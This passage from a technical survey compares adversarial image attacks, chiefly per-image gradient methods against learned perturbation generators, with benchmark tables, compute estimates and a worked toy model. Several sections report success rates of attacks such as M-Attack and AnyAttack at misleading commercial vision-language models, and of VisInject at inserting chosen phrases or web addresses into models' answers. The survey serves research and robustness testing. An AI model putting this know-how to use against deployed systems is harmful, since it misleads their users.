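Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, returned to optimising each image separately. They had noticed that failed perturbations tended to be spread almost uniformly over the image, with no recognisable detail. Their attack, M-Attack, takes a random crop of the altered image at each step, enlarges it, and moves its embedding towards that of the target or of a crop from it:

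maximise the average over surrogates f of [cosine similarity of f(crop of x + δ) and f(crop of t)]

The update is an iterated sign step within the budget, as in PGD. Because the crop keeps changing, many overlapping regions must each resemble the target on their own. When Li and colleagues compared whole images instead, the altered image came closest to the target on the surrogates but fooled the commercial models least often. This supports the idea that an image optimized very well on the surrogates can work poorly on other models.

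They used AnyAttack as a baseline and scored both attacks more strictly than Zhang and colleagues had. The commercial model described the altered image and the target image separately, and a language model then judged whether the two descriptions were similar enough. These are the success rates on 100 pairs of images:

| Model | AnyAttack, 16/255 | M-Attack, 16/255 | AnyAttack, 8/255 | M-Attack, 8/255 |
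|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 95% | 13% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 48% | 78% | 14% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 | 23% | 29% | 6% | 5% |

M-Attack and AnyAttack perform similarly on Claude 3.5, where AnyAttack is ahead by one image at the smaller budget. M-Attack wins easily on the other models. Its advantage at 8/255 may come partly from Zhang and colleagues having pretrained AnyAttack's decoder for 16/255.

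Few attacks made the model describe the whole target image. Li and colleagues labelled each target image with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". On GPT-4o at the larger budget, the model's description matched at least one keyword for 44 per cent of AnyAttack's images, at least half for 20 per cent and all of them for 4 per cent. M-Attack's figures were 82, 54 and 13 per cent. Some failed attacks still affected the model's answers. When AnyAttack failed on Gemini 2.0, 76 per cent of the answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

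AnyAttack's noise is also easier to see than M-Attack's. Under the same limit of 16/255 (0.063), AnyAttack changed each value by 0.048 on average and M-Attack by 0.030. Li and colleagues described AnyAttack's noise as template-like.

### Tests on the models of 2026

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack's gradients at successive steps were almost at right angles to each other, even when the crops largely overlapped. Much of each step therefore reflected the particular crop. Their revision, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradient over several crops before each step and also compares the altered image with pictures similar to the target. The table gives success rates at 16/255, on 1,000 pairs of images except for Claude, which they tested on 100:

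| Model | AnyAttack | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 32% | 61% |
| Grok 4.7 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 72% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31% | 85% | 97% |

AnyAttack comes within six points of M-Attack on the three GPT-6 models. In the smaller main test, with 100 pairs, the gap was 12 points on Astra and 21 on Sol, so small samples can mislead here. AnyAttack is far behind on the other three models. At 8/255, its success rate is below 10 per cent on all five models tested.

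These results do not isolate the effect of pretraining a generator, because the attacks also use different surrogates. Adding two image models of other kinds to M-Attack-V2's surrogates raised its success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points. A per-image attack can use a better surrogate immediately, whereas a decoder needs more training first. *AnyAttack* is still a common baseline, for example in *When Background Matters* (2026), which attacks medical vision-language models.

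Zhao and colleagues also tested both attacks on GPT-4o with unusual clean images. AnyAttack succeeded on 5 per cent of chest X-rays and 5 per cent of overhead images, while M-Attack succeeded on 92 per cent and 93 per cent respectively. The unusual images may not be the main cause of AnyAttack's low success, because it also succeeded only 5 per cent of the time in a separate test with JPEG compression. Still, noise that cannot adapt to the clean image might well fail on such pictures.

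In a study of how visible the noise was, ten people each looked at 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84 per cent of AnyAttack's images and 30 per cent of M-Attack's. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these percentages compare the attacks with one another but don't measure how often a person would notice the noise unprompted.

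### Sending a phrase through the decoder

Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, first optimised an abstract image to make several models answer with a chosen phrase, whatever the question. They then used this image as the target for AnyAttack's published pretrained encoder and decoder, and added the resulting noise to ordinary photographs and screenshots. With seven phrases, seven pictures and four small open models, they collected 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean picture and one to its altered version.

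By a comparison of wording, 66.4 per cent of the answers changed, and a language model judged 46.6 per cent to have changed substantially. Only 50 answers, or 0.756 per cent, contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and two contained the phrase itself. Both of these came from attempts to insert a web address. (Liu and Lao checked the judge against what they call a human labeller, which was in fact another language model.)

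If any changed answer counted as a success, the attack would look very strong here, but it almost never delivers the attacker's message. The result is weaker evidence about how well AnyAttack does what it was designed for, because Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder to convey what a picture shows, and a picture's embedding may not preserve an exact string of words.

The results behind the 66.4 per cent average also differed sharply between models. Nearly every answer changed on three of them, but none of 2,205 changed on the fourth, BLIP-2. Liu and Lao suggest that the attack may fail on BLIP-2 because the model compresses the image into a small set of internal tokens, or because their pipeline shrinks the image before BLIP-2 receives it. The compression is unlikely to be a complete defence, since Zhang and colleagues moved BLIP-2's captions towards the target image, with a CIDEr score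 of 13.3 compared with at most 3.6 for AttackVLM.

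## Speed and success measured side by side

After training, AnyAttack's decoder makes the noise for a new target image in one pass, while M-Attack optimises each pair of images separately. The simplest way to compare how much computation such methods need is to count passes through the model that supplies the gradients. A forward pass computes the logits, a backward pass computes the input gradient from them, and the two take broadly similar amounts of computation.

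| Attack on one input | Forward passes (classifier) | Backward passes (classifier) | Passes through a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10-step attack | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 300-step attack | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Learned generator | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ten steps is a common length for untargeted transfer attacks, and 300 for targeted ones.

### Frame rates

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, timed a generator against seven direction methods. PAR-AdvGAN is a version of AdvGAN that applies its generator repeatedly. In each round, the generator takes the current image and the clean input x_0, and outputs a further perturbation:

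x_t = clip(x_{t−1} + G(x_{t−1}, x_0))

The table gives speeds in images per second, with three ImageNet classifiers as the surrogate:

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Iterated sign steps | 10.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Iterated sign steps with momentum | 42.7 | 26 | 16.4 |
| One sign step | 176.5 | 116.7 | 76.1 |
| PAR-AdvGAN | 335.5 | 291.3 | 332.8 |

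PAR-AdvGAN is 61 to 158.5 times as fast as PGD, but only 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as one sign step. Its advantage is greatest on Inception-ResNet v2, where the direction methods are slowest. The generator's speed hardly changes between classifiers, because it does not use the classifier after training.

The large ratios depend mainly on how many steps PGD took. On Inception v3, one sign step takes 5.7 milliseconds and PGD takes 182, about as long as 32 such steps. By the same arithmetic, the plain iterated attack took about 17 steps and the momentum attack about four. Momentum does not make a step faster, so these two attacks probably ran for different numbers of steps.

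Zhang and colleagues also compared how well the attacks transfer. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and the smallest of three perturbation sizes, PAR-AdvGAN fooled seven other models on an average of 55.6 per cent of images, compared with 31.0 per cent for the original AdvGAN and 38.3 per cent for the best direction method. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, PAR-AdvGAN no longer leads the direction methods (52.2 per cent against 52.8). None of the direction methods compared is newer than 2019. The results for a transformer surrogate also seem to contain a copying error, since AdvGAN's success rates at the smallest size match those of one direction method to the decimal on all eight target models.

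### When training pays for itself

Frame rates leave out training. Each training image needs about one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, the same as one step of a direction method. Ignoring the cost of running the generator itself, the two approaches have used equal computation when

number of inputs attacked = training images / steps per input

| Generator | Training images | Break-even against 1 step | Against 10 steps | Against 300 steps |
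|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ATN on ImageNet | 128,000 | 128,000 | 12,800 | about 430 |
| 1,000 ATNs, one per class | 128 million | 128 million | 12.8 million | about 430,000 |
| AnyAttack, pretraining only | about 936 million | 936 million | 94 million | 3.1 million |

Even counting its training, an ATN for a single target class uses less total compute than a 300-step attack after relatively few inputs. An attacker who wants to be able to target any ImageNet class needs a thousand ATNs, and must attack a thousand times as many inputs before they save compute. AnyAttack covers every target with one decoder, but its pretraining takes as much compute as a 300-step attack on about 3.1 million inputs.

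These estimates favour the generator. If the generator is as large as the classifier, each training image takes twice as much compute as estimated, and each later use takes half as much as an attack step because it needs only a forward pass. The ATN would then use less total compute than a 10-step attack after about 27,000 inputs (256,000/(10 − 0.5)). Compared with a single sign step, the threshold would rise from 128,000 inputs to 512,000. AnyAttack also adds each noise to five different photographs during pretraining, so it may take several passes per image instead of one.

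Most research tests are too small for training an ATN to save computation. Running ten steps on 1,000 images takes 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes, less than a tenth of the computation needed to train one ATN. Running 300 steps on the same images takes more computation than training one ATN, but if each image has a randomly chosen target, the test would require hundreds of ATNs, one for each distinct target.

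When an attacker has to keep up with a video, speed can matter more than total computation, even if only a few frames are to be altered. PGD, at 5.5 images per second, could not keep up with a video of 25 frames per second, but PAR-AdvGAN could. A single sign step is also fast enough, if its lower success rate is acceptable. However, an attacker who switches to a better surrogate has to train the generator again and spread that computation over a new set of images.

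### Untargeted transfer at a large budget

The broadest recent comparison is *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, from February 2026. It tests attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images at a perturbation budget of 16/255, with ten steps for the untargeted direction methods. The 13 target models are four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. The direction methods below all use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the overall average includes results on that model. The three middle columns average the benchmark's separate results within each group.

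| Attack | ResNet-50 | Three other convolutional models | Four transformers | Five defences | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% | 30.3% |
| Iterated sign steps | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 27.7% |
| Iterated, with momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| MEF (direction method) | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 77.5% |
| OPS (direction method) | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
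| LTP (generator) | 99.6% | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| Relativistic generator | 97.1% | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| GE-AdvGAN (generator) | 68.1% | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.2% |

Taking ten sign steps instead of one doubles the success rate on the surrogate but lowers it on almost every other model. The average across those other models falls from 28.7 per cent with one step to 21.7 per cent with ten.

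MEF, the best of the benchmark's gradient-based attacks, looks for points whose neighbours also have a high loss, in the hope that other models share these broad regions. Its ten steps take more computation than ten ordinary steps, because it also samples gradients around each point. LTP, a generator trained to disrupt a surrogate's middle layer, comes within three percentage points of MEF's success rate in a single pass. OPS, which computes gradients through many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image, beats both by a wide margin. The benchmark recommends that future papers report how much computation attacks use, but it gives no running times, so readers cannot tell how much each extra percentage point of success requires.

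Some of the averages are not fully comparable. The benchmark's default surrogate is ResNet-50, but GE-AdvGAN fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50 (90.1 per cent against 68.1), which suggests it may have been trained against a different model. Another generator, DSVA, learned from two self-supervised transformers instead. The success rate also counts every wrong label. The adversarially trained defence mislabels about 40 per cent of images under even the weakest attacks, and many of those errors would probably occur without an attack.

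Two of the seven entries that the benchmark calls "generation-based" appear to be direction methods. FAP optimises a perturbation over selected frequency components, and DiffAttack manipulates an image's representation inside a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Neither description mentions a network trained in advance to make adversarial examples. They averaged 42.9 and 48.2 per cent respectively. Counting them as direction methods would raise the generators' mean from 55.8 to 59.9 per cent.

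The benchmark advises against comparing attacks from different categories, partly because an attacker can often combine them. For example, an attacker could choose a gradient as MEF does and also transform the image as OPS does. A ranking of single methods can therefore underestimate how well direction methods work together.

### The same question at half the budget

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, searched for the best combination of known additions to iterated sign steps. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, uses a budget of 8/255 and 5,000 ImageNet images that all ten of its original models classify correctly. The best combination uses a form of momentum. At every step, it also adds random noise, drops random patches of the perturbation, and resizes, pads and shifts the image. It runs for 100 steps with one altered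 copy per step, so it needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes.

Here all the attacks used a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The table gives the accuracy that remains after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ViT-B (transformer) | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned iterated attack | 3.1% | 7.1% | 49.5% | 31.1% |
| GAPF (generator) | 7.2% | 6.2% | 85.8% | 52.9% |
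| BIA (generator) | 31.3% | 19.2% | 91.2% | 68.2% |
| Relativistic generator | 35.2% | 31.5% | 85.1% | 70.0% |
| TTP (targeted generator) | 44.0% | 32.1% | 94.5% | 77.9% |
| C-GSP (targeted generator) | 52.5% | 43.7% | 90.2% | 80.2% |

The best generator, GAPF, is slightly ahead on VGG-19 but far behind on the transformer. TTP and C-GSP do worst, partly because they aim for a particular wrong class and this test doesn't measure whether they reach it.

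Whether generators beat direction methods depends on which direction method is the baseline. Plain iterated sign steps, computed on a ResNet-50, left an average accuracy of 87.8 per cent, so every generator in the table would have beaten them, but the tuned attack beats every generator. A paper that compares a new generator only with the plain attack can therefore report a large gain over direction methods, even though combining published additions to that attack would have reversed the result.

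However, the test favors the winning mixture, because Li and colleagues chose it by its performance on the same ten models, while they ran the generators using their official implementations. Some of the 22-point lead over GAPF may come from this difference, but a large part probably does not, since the additions are standard.

Weak baselines also distort comparisons among direction methods. Li and colleagues examined an attack that computes 20 gradients per step at points with added noise, which earlier papers had compared with attacks that compute only one. A simple baseline with the same noise and the same number of gradients outperformed it. Li and colleagues found the same for two other attacks and concluded that most of the benefit came from averaging gradients over altered copies of the input.

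Both benchmarks include the relativistic generator, so comparing its results gives a rough idea of how much the budget matters. With a budget of 16/255, it fooled ResNet-50 on 97.1 per cent of images and a ViT on 38.3 per cent. With a budget of 8/255, the rates were 64.8 and 14.9 per cent. The surrogates and test images may differ between the benchmarks, so the smaller budget may not explain the whole drop.

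### Targeted attacks at two budgets

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches directly in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They ran ordinary targeted attacks for 160 steps, then took further steps to strengthen the surrogate's internal features for the target class and weaken those for the original class. They averaged the images along the way instead of keeping the last one. They compared this method with TTP, which uses a separate generator for each target, and C-GSP, which uses a class-conditional generator.

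With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, these are the shares of images that reached the target class, averaged over ten classes and three other models:

| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | Share of success kept at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned logit attack | 30.6% | 59.1% | 52% |
| Best fine-tuned attack | 33.0% | 60.9% | 54% |
| TTP | 29.5% | 64.9% | 45% |
| C-GSP | 6.3% | 51.5% | 12% |

TTP leads at the larger budget, 16/255, but falls behind at the smaller one. Its lead comes entirely from Inception v3, where it succeeded on 39.8 per cent of images, compared with 24.4 per cent for the best fine-tuned attack. On the other two models, the fine-tuned attack was one or two percentage points ahead.

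Zeng and colleagues attribute the generators' losses to their reliance on recognisable features of the target, which need a large enough perturbation budget to appear. A simpler cause may also contribute. The researchers downloaded the ten TTP generators pretrained and presumably used the same weights at both budgets. A direction method solves the problem afresh for each budget, so it avoids changes that the limit would later cut off. The comparison did not include generators trained at 8/255, which would show how much of the drop comes from reusing the weights.

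The same researchers also developed a stronger direction method. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, noticed that different models look for the target class in different parts of an image. Their method divides the image into 16 blocks. At every step, it picks nine blocks at random, pads each to full size and pushes all nine, along with the whole image, towards the target. At a budget of 16/255, again with ten target classes and a ResNet-50 surrogate, the average success rates on four other models were:

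| Attack | Success |
|---|---|
| "Everywhere" with CFM | 75.5% |
| TTP | 59.8% |
| "Everywhere" with the next-best attack | 57.9% |
| "Everywhere" with the logit loss | 53.9% |
| C-GSP | 47.3% |

CFM mixes features from other clean images into the surrogate's layers while the attack runs. TTP beat the other five direction methods in the test, so direction methods won only because of this one combination. It also takes a lot of compute. Each of its 200 steps processes ten images, so every adversarial example requires 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes. The passes needed to train one ImageNet ATN would produce just 64 adversarial examples this way. Zeng and colleagues concede that trained generators are much more efficient for each new image.

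Both studies limited the comparison to ten target classes because of the compute needed to train generators. Everywhere Attack's main tests use random targets and four surrogates, so TTP would need 4,000 generators to be included. The limit probably helps C-GSP, since a conditional generator tends to perform worse as its number of classes grows. It also hides a practical advantage of direction methods, which can target a new class without any preparation.

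The 2026 benchmark also compares targeted attacks, with 300 steps for direction methods and a budget of 16/255. Its best generator, M3D, averaged 46.8 per cent over the 13 models. M3D trains against two surrogates at once and penalises perturbations on which their outputs differ. "Everywhere" averaged 41.3 per cent. L2T, an untargeted method that learns which image transformations to apply, reached 56.6 per cent when the researchers gave it a target.

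The plain logit attack averaged 14.8 per cent there, and it reached the target on only 57.2 per cent of images on its own surrogate. Eight other direction methods with the same surrogate reached it on at least 99 per cent. An attack with 300 steps and access to the surrogate's gradients should not fail that often on the surrogate, so its settings may have been poor. Anyone who used its results as a baseline would overestimate almost any rival.

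### Training data that the surrogate and target share

All these comparisons use surrogates and targets trained on ImageNet. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) object that a real attacker may know neither the target's training images nor its list of classes. Their table of earlier attacks shows that the surrogate and target share both in most evaluations.

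To remove this help, they collected about two million images from online services and trained surrogates on some of them. The simplest surrogates only detected whether an image belonged to one class. Generators trained against these lowered the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers by 10.7 to 20.5 per cent on average, depending on the generator's design and the kind of random noise it received. A generator with about half as many parameters as the original lowered accuracy more with both kinds of noise.

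Those drops are small compared with the success rates in the benchmarks, but they do not isolate the effect of shared data, because a surrogate limited to one class differs from an ImageNet classifier in much more than training images. Shared data can also help both families through the surrogate, and it may help a generator again through the generator's own training images. This second benefit is probably smaller, given how well generators trained on paintings worked on photographs.

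### White-box tests and AutoAttack

Transfer does not matter to someone testing the robustness of their own model. The tester has the weights and wants the worst perturbation within the budget for each image. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built for this purpose, runs four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, which still works when the model is overconfident.
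3. A targeted version of FAB, which succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the budget.
4. Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, using only the model's scores.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four attacks, so the attacks do not all have to work on every model. If a defence hides the model's gradient, the first three may fail, but Square Attack does not use gradients and can still find an error.

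All four are direction methods. A learned generator would fit poorly into such a tool, because the tester would have to train a new one for every model and choose its architecture, loss weights and training length. Croce and Hein wanted attacks that work without such adjustments. An ATN would also take longer overall than a 10-step attack, because a robustness test usually covers from 1,000 to 10,000 images, too few to make up for the time spent training it.

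The amortisation gap is another disadvantage of learning a mapping, but it can be small in practice. On the PGD-trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, AdvGAN came within half a percentage point of AutoAttack. Adding AdvGAN to AutoAttack's four attacks would lower the measured accuracy only if it fooled some images that all four had missed, and we can't tell from the two averages whether it did.

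## How the categories relate to one another

An attack can raise the loss on the correct class, lower the loss on a chosen wrong class, or move the input to the nearest decision boundary. These three attacks can move an input in different directions, but they all compute their steps from the same gradients. Learned generators also use those gradients during training.

### Three directions from one set of gradients

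For a rival class k, let w_k be the gradient of its logit minus the gradient of the correct class's logit, as in DeepFool. This is the direction in which k gains on the correct class fastest. The gradient of the loss on the correct class is then a sum of these directions, weighted by the rivals' probabilities:

gradient of L(x, y) = sum over k ≠ y of p_k w_k

The gradient of the loss on a target t is the same sum minus w_t. A targeted attack lowers that loss, so it moves along

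w_t − (sum over k ≠ y of p_k w_k)

DeepFool moves along a single w_k, the one for the nearest boundary. These formulas hold at the current point of any differentiable classifier. In a linear softmax classifier such as the toy model, the w_k are the same at every input and only the probabilities change.

With two classes, there is only one other class to move toward, so all three vectors point in the same direction and differ only in length. If we remove class C from the toy model, the loss gradient at (0, 0) is 0.269 w_B, the targeted direction is 0.731 w_B and DeepFool's step is 4 w_B.

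With C restored, w_B is (0.5, 0) and w_C is (0, 4), and the attacks combine them in different proportions:

| Attack at (0, 0) | Weight on w_B | Weight on w_C | Direction (length 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on A | 0.265 | 0.013 | (0.929, 0.370) |
| Lower the loss on B | 0.735 | −0.013 | (0.990, −0.142) |
| Lower the loss on C | −0.265 | 0.987 | (−0.034, 0.999) |
| Relativistic loss | 0.333 | 0.333 | (0.124, 0.992) |
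| Carlini-Wagner margin for C | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| DeepFool | 0 | 0.25 | (0, 1) |

The first and last directions are 68 degrees apart. The Carlini-Wagner margin gives the same direction as DeepFool because its target happens to be the nearest class, and A still has the highest score of the classes other than the target.

The directions tend to agree near a boundary, where the correct class and one rival usually share most of the probability. When the path of small gradient steps reaches C at (0.74, 1), the loss gradient is within 4 degrees of DeepFool's direction. The loss gradient's direction also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the logits by a large constant puts almost all the weight on the runner-up, B, while dividing them by a large constant makes the weights nearly equal, as in the relativistic loss. A temperature can therefore change an attack's direction as well as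 the size of its gradient.

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2023) applies the chain rule to attacks in general. The gradient of any loss with respect to the input is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's outputs, multiplied by the Jacobian, which contains each output's gradient with respect to the input. This product is a weighted sum of the outputs' gradients, and PGD can compute it in one backward pass, however many classes there are. DeepFool needs a separate gradient for each rival class it considers, which is probably why it used far more backward passes than forward passes on ResNet-50.

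### What a generator learns to approximate

A direction method solves a new optimisation problem for each input. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes the alternative of training a model to predict the solutions to many similar problems, which spreads the cost of solving them. There are two main ways to train such a model:

- With regression, the developer first solves many problems and then trains the model to reproduce the solutions.
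- With objective-based training, the model learns to make the original objective as good as possible on average, without ever receiving a solution.

Adversarial Transformation Networks and AdvGAN use objective-based training. Regression would instead run PGD on thousands of images and teach a network to copy the perturbations. Amos warns that this can fail when a problem has several solutions. If half the attacks on (0, 0) return (2, 0) and half return (0, 1), a network trained to minimise the squared error would learn their average, (1, 0.5), which leaves the input in A. Mądry and colleagues found PGD perturbations nearly at right angles to each other on a single image, so averaging could be a serious problem in practice.

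Ordinary gradient descent is a special case of objective-based training in which the model's output is its own parameters and the training set is a single input. Each update then changes the solution directly. PGD works this way, with the perturbation as the parameters, except that it uses the sign of the gradient and projects the perturbation back into the allowed set after each step. Training the same kind of model on many images produces a universal perturbation, and making its output also depend on the image produces a learned generator.

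Learned generators share some weaknesses with direction methods. If a classifier is so confident about an image that the gradient rounds to zero, PGD cannot move the image and a generator learns nothing from it. But the generator may still fool the classifier on that image with a pattern learned from others. Amos suggests that objective-based training works best where gradient descent can already solve the problem, but allows for such exceptions.

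In one of Amos's examples, from statistical inference, a trained network was about 25,000 times as fast as an optimiser running 2,000 steps. PAR-AdvGAN's speed advantage over PGD was far smaller, largely because PGD needs far fewer steps. Amos also notes that networks that don't use the objective after training tend to work best when solutions have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and an ImageNet perturbation has far more.

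### Working out the amortisation gap

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) introduced the amortisation gap in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network estimates which hidden variables could have produced an image. The gap measures how much worse its estimates are than estimates optimised separately for each image. In the researchers' simpler model, the gap was 1.34 nats (a unit of log-probability) on MNIST and 4.22 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. With larger encoders, it fell to 1.11 and 3.09. They measured the gap on training images, so a network can have one even on inputs it has trained on.

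For attacks, the toy model shows how the gap arises. Add a second clean input, (1.8, −3), also in A's region. It is 0.2 from the boundary with B and 4 from the boundary with C. The shortest single perturbation that works for both inputs takes the first to C and the second to B:

| Input | Best separate perturbation | Length | Best shared perturbation | Length | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | (0.2, 1) | 1.02 | 0.02 |
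| (1.8, −3) | (0.2, 0) | 0.20 | (0.2, 1) | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Mean | | 0.60 | | 1.02 | 0.42 |

This gap affects the success rate only at some budgets. With an L2 budget of 1.01, separate attacks fool the model on both inputs, but a shared perturbation fools it on only one. With a budget of 1.03, both approaches succeed on both inputs, even though the shared perturbation is five times longer than necessary for the second input.

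A generator that uses its input can close the gap on these two points. The rule δ = (x1/9, 1 + x2/3) gives exactly (0, 1) for the first and (0.2, 0) for the second. But at (0.9, −1.5), halfway between them, it gives (0.1, 0.5), which leaves the input in A. The best perturbation at that point is (1.1, 0).

A larger network would do better, but could not remove the gap everywhere. Where the two boundaries are equally far away, the best perturbation switches abruptly from crossing one to crossing the other. At the input (1, 0), for instance, the perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) work equally well. An ordinary neural network can't make this switch, because its output changes continuously with its input. If it succeeds on every input, sending some to B and others to C, it must push at least one input across both boundaries. At (1, 0), that takes the perturbation (1, 1), which has length 1.41 instead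 of 1. The generator could send every input to C instead, but this would take a perturbation of length 4 at (1.8, −3). A generator with a fixed target avoids the abrupt switch, at least in the toy model. For target C, the best perturbation is (0, 1 − x2), which changes smoothly.

The gap also depends on the network's input. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that make statistical predictions from a set of data points. In its experiments, as the set grew, the gap shrank much faster for networks that received a fuller summary of the points. AnyAttack's decoder does not receive the clean image, so even a larger decoder could not adapt the noise to that image.

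### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is the output of a generator that ignores its input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, compute one by repeating DeepFool over a set of training images:

1. Start with a perturbation v of zero.
2. Take the next image x. If x + v already fools the classifier, skip it.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest further change that takes x + v across a boundary, and add this to v.
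4. Project v back into the budget.
5. Keep going through the images until v fools a large enough share of them.

On the two toy inputs, the first DeepFool step gives v = (0, 1). Adding v moves the second input to (1.8, −2), where DeepFool adds (0.2, 0) to v. The result, (0.2, 1), is the smallest shared perturbation in this example, but the method is not designed to find the smallest one and generally will not.

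On ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training images and an L-infinity budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255. A single perturbation changed the label of 93.7 per cent of unseen images for VGG-F, 84.0 per cent for ResNet-152 and 77.8 per cent for VGG-19, the lowest of the six classifiers tested. Iterated attacks on single images usually fool the model they are computed on almost every time, so using the same perturbation for every image lowered the success rate by perhaps 6 to 22 percentage points. This loss is small, which helps explain why several generators learned to produce nearly the same perturbation for every image.

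The perturbation computed on VGG-19 also fooled the other five classifiers on 53.6 to 73.5 per cent of images. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of images.

The researchers also reported that changing the order of the images gave diverse perturbations, whereas Mopuri and colleagues found that doing so gave nearly the same perturbation each time. The evidence for diversity was a cosine similarity of at most 0.1 between any two of five perturbations. Two random perturbations of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.003, so a value near 0.1 would still suggest some shared structure, and the five did have a similar visible pattern.

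Some methods also fall between using one perturbation for all images and using a different one for each image. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) computes one perturbation per class, which an attacker can add to images to stop the model from predicting that class.

A universal perturbation is hard to place in either family. The attacker computes it using the steps of a direction method, but can then apply it to new images without using the classifier, as with a learned generator. If methods are grouped by when the attacker does the optimisation, it belongs with the generators.

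### Attacks that combine both families

Amos calls a model fully amortised if it does not use the objective after training, and semi-amortised if it does. Applied to attacks, this separates two questions that the two-family division runs together:

| | No classifier needed for a new input | Classifier needed for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to attack beforehand | Learned generators, universal perturbations | Generators with gradient refinement, learned update rules |
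| Not trained | Random noise | PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, Boundary Attack |

The simplest hybrid starts from a generator's output and refines it with gradient steps. In the toy model, the shared perturbation (0.2, 1) moves (1.8, −3) to the boundary with B. The projection from *SuperDeepFool* then keeps only the part perpendicular to that boundary, (0.2, 0). This takes one gradient calculation and shortens the perturbation from about 1.02 to 0.2, which removes the whole gap of 0.82.

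An attacker can also save computation by refining only the generator's failed outputs. Amos recommends this approach for problems where solutions are easy to check, and checking an adversarial example takes one forward pass. Suppose a generator succeeds on 900 of 1,000 images, and each of its passes takes as much computation as a pass through the classifier. Generating and checking the examples takes 2,000 passes. A 10-step attack on the 100 failures, at two passes per step, takes another 2,000, while running it on every image would take 20,000. The saving would be smaller if the generator's training were counted or if the failures needed more than ten steps.

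In a learned update rule, a network receives the current solution and its gradient, and outputs the next step. A plain gradient step is one rule such a network could learn. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) describes similar hybrids in statistical inference as a way to combine the speed of a trained network with the accuracy of a search. However, Amos reports that update rules learned entirely from scratch can be unstable and overfit, and that the more successful methods learn only a starting point or a few parts of the update. PAR-AdvGAN also works in several steps, but its network receives no gradient, so it is still a learned generator.

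Diffusion models, which create images through a series of small denoising steps, can be used in either family of methods. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual-Flow* that earlier diffusion-based attacks used the classifier's gradients to optimise each adversarial example. These attacks, like DiffAttack in the 2026 transfer benchmark, are direction methods because the networks they use were trained to make images rather than to attack.

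*Dual-Flow* instead trains the diffusion model to attack. The original model moves the clean image several steps towards noise. A fine-tuned copy, which also receives the target class, then brings it back along a different path, and the method clips the result to the perturbation budget. The method uses the classifier's gradient only during training. At attack time the image moves step by step, as in PGD, but the network supplies the direction.

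Chen and colleagues tested targeted attacks at a budget of 16/255, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and eight target classes:

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Average on six unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated sign steps with momentum | 99.90% | 0.48% |
| Logit loss | 99.60% | 3.18% |
| SU (direction method) | 99.59% | 4.26% |
| C-GSP (generator) | 93.40% | 51.08% |
| Dual-Flow | 90.08% | 73.96% |

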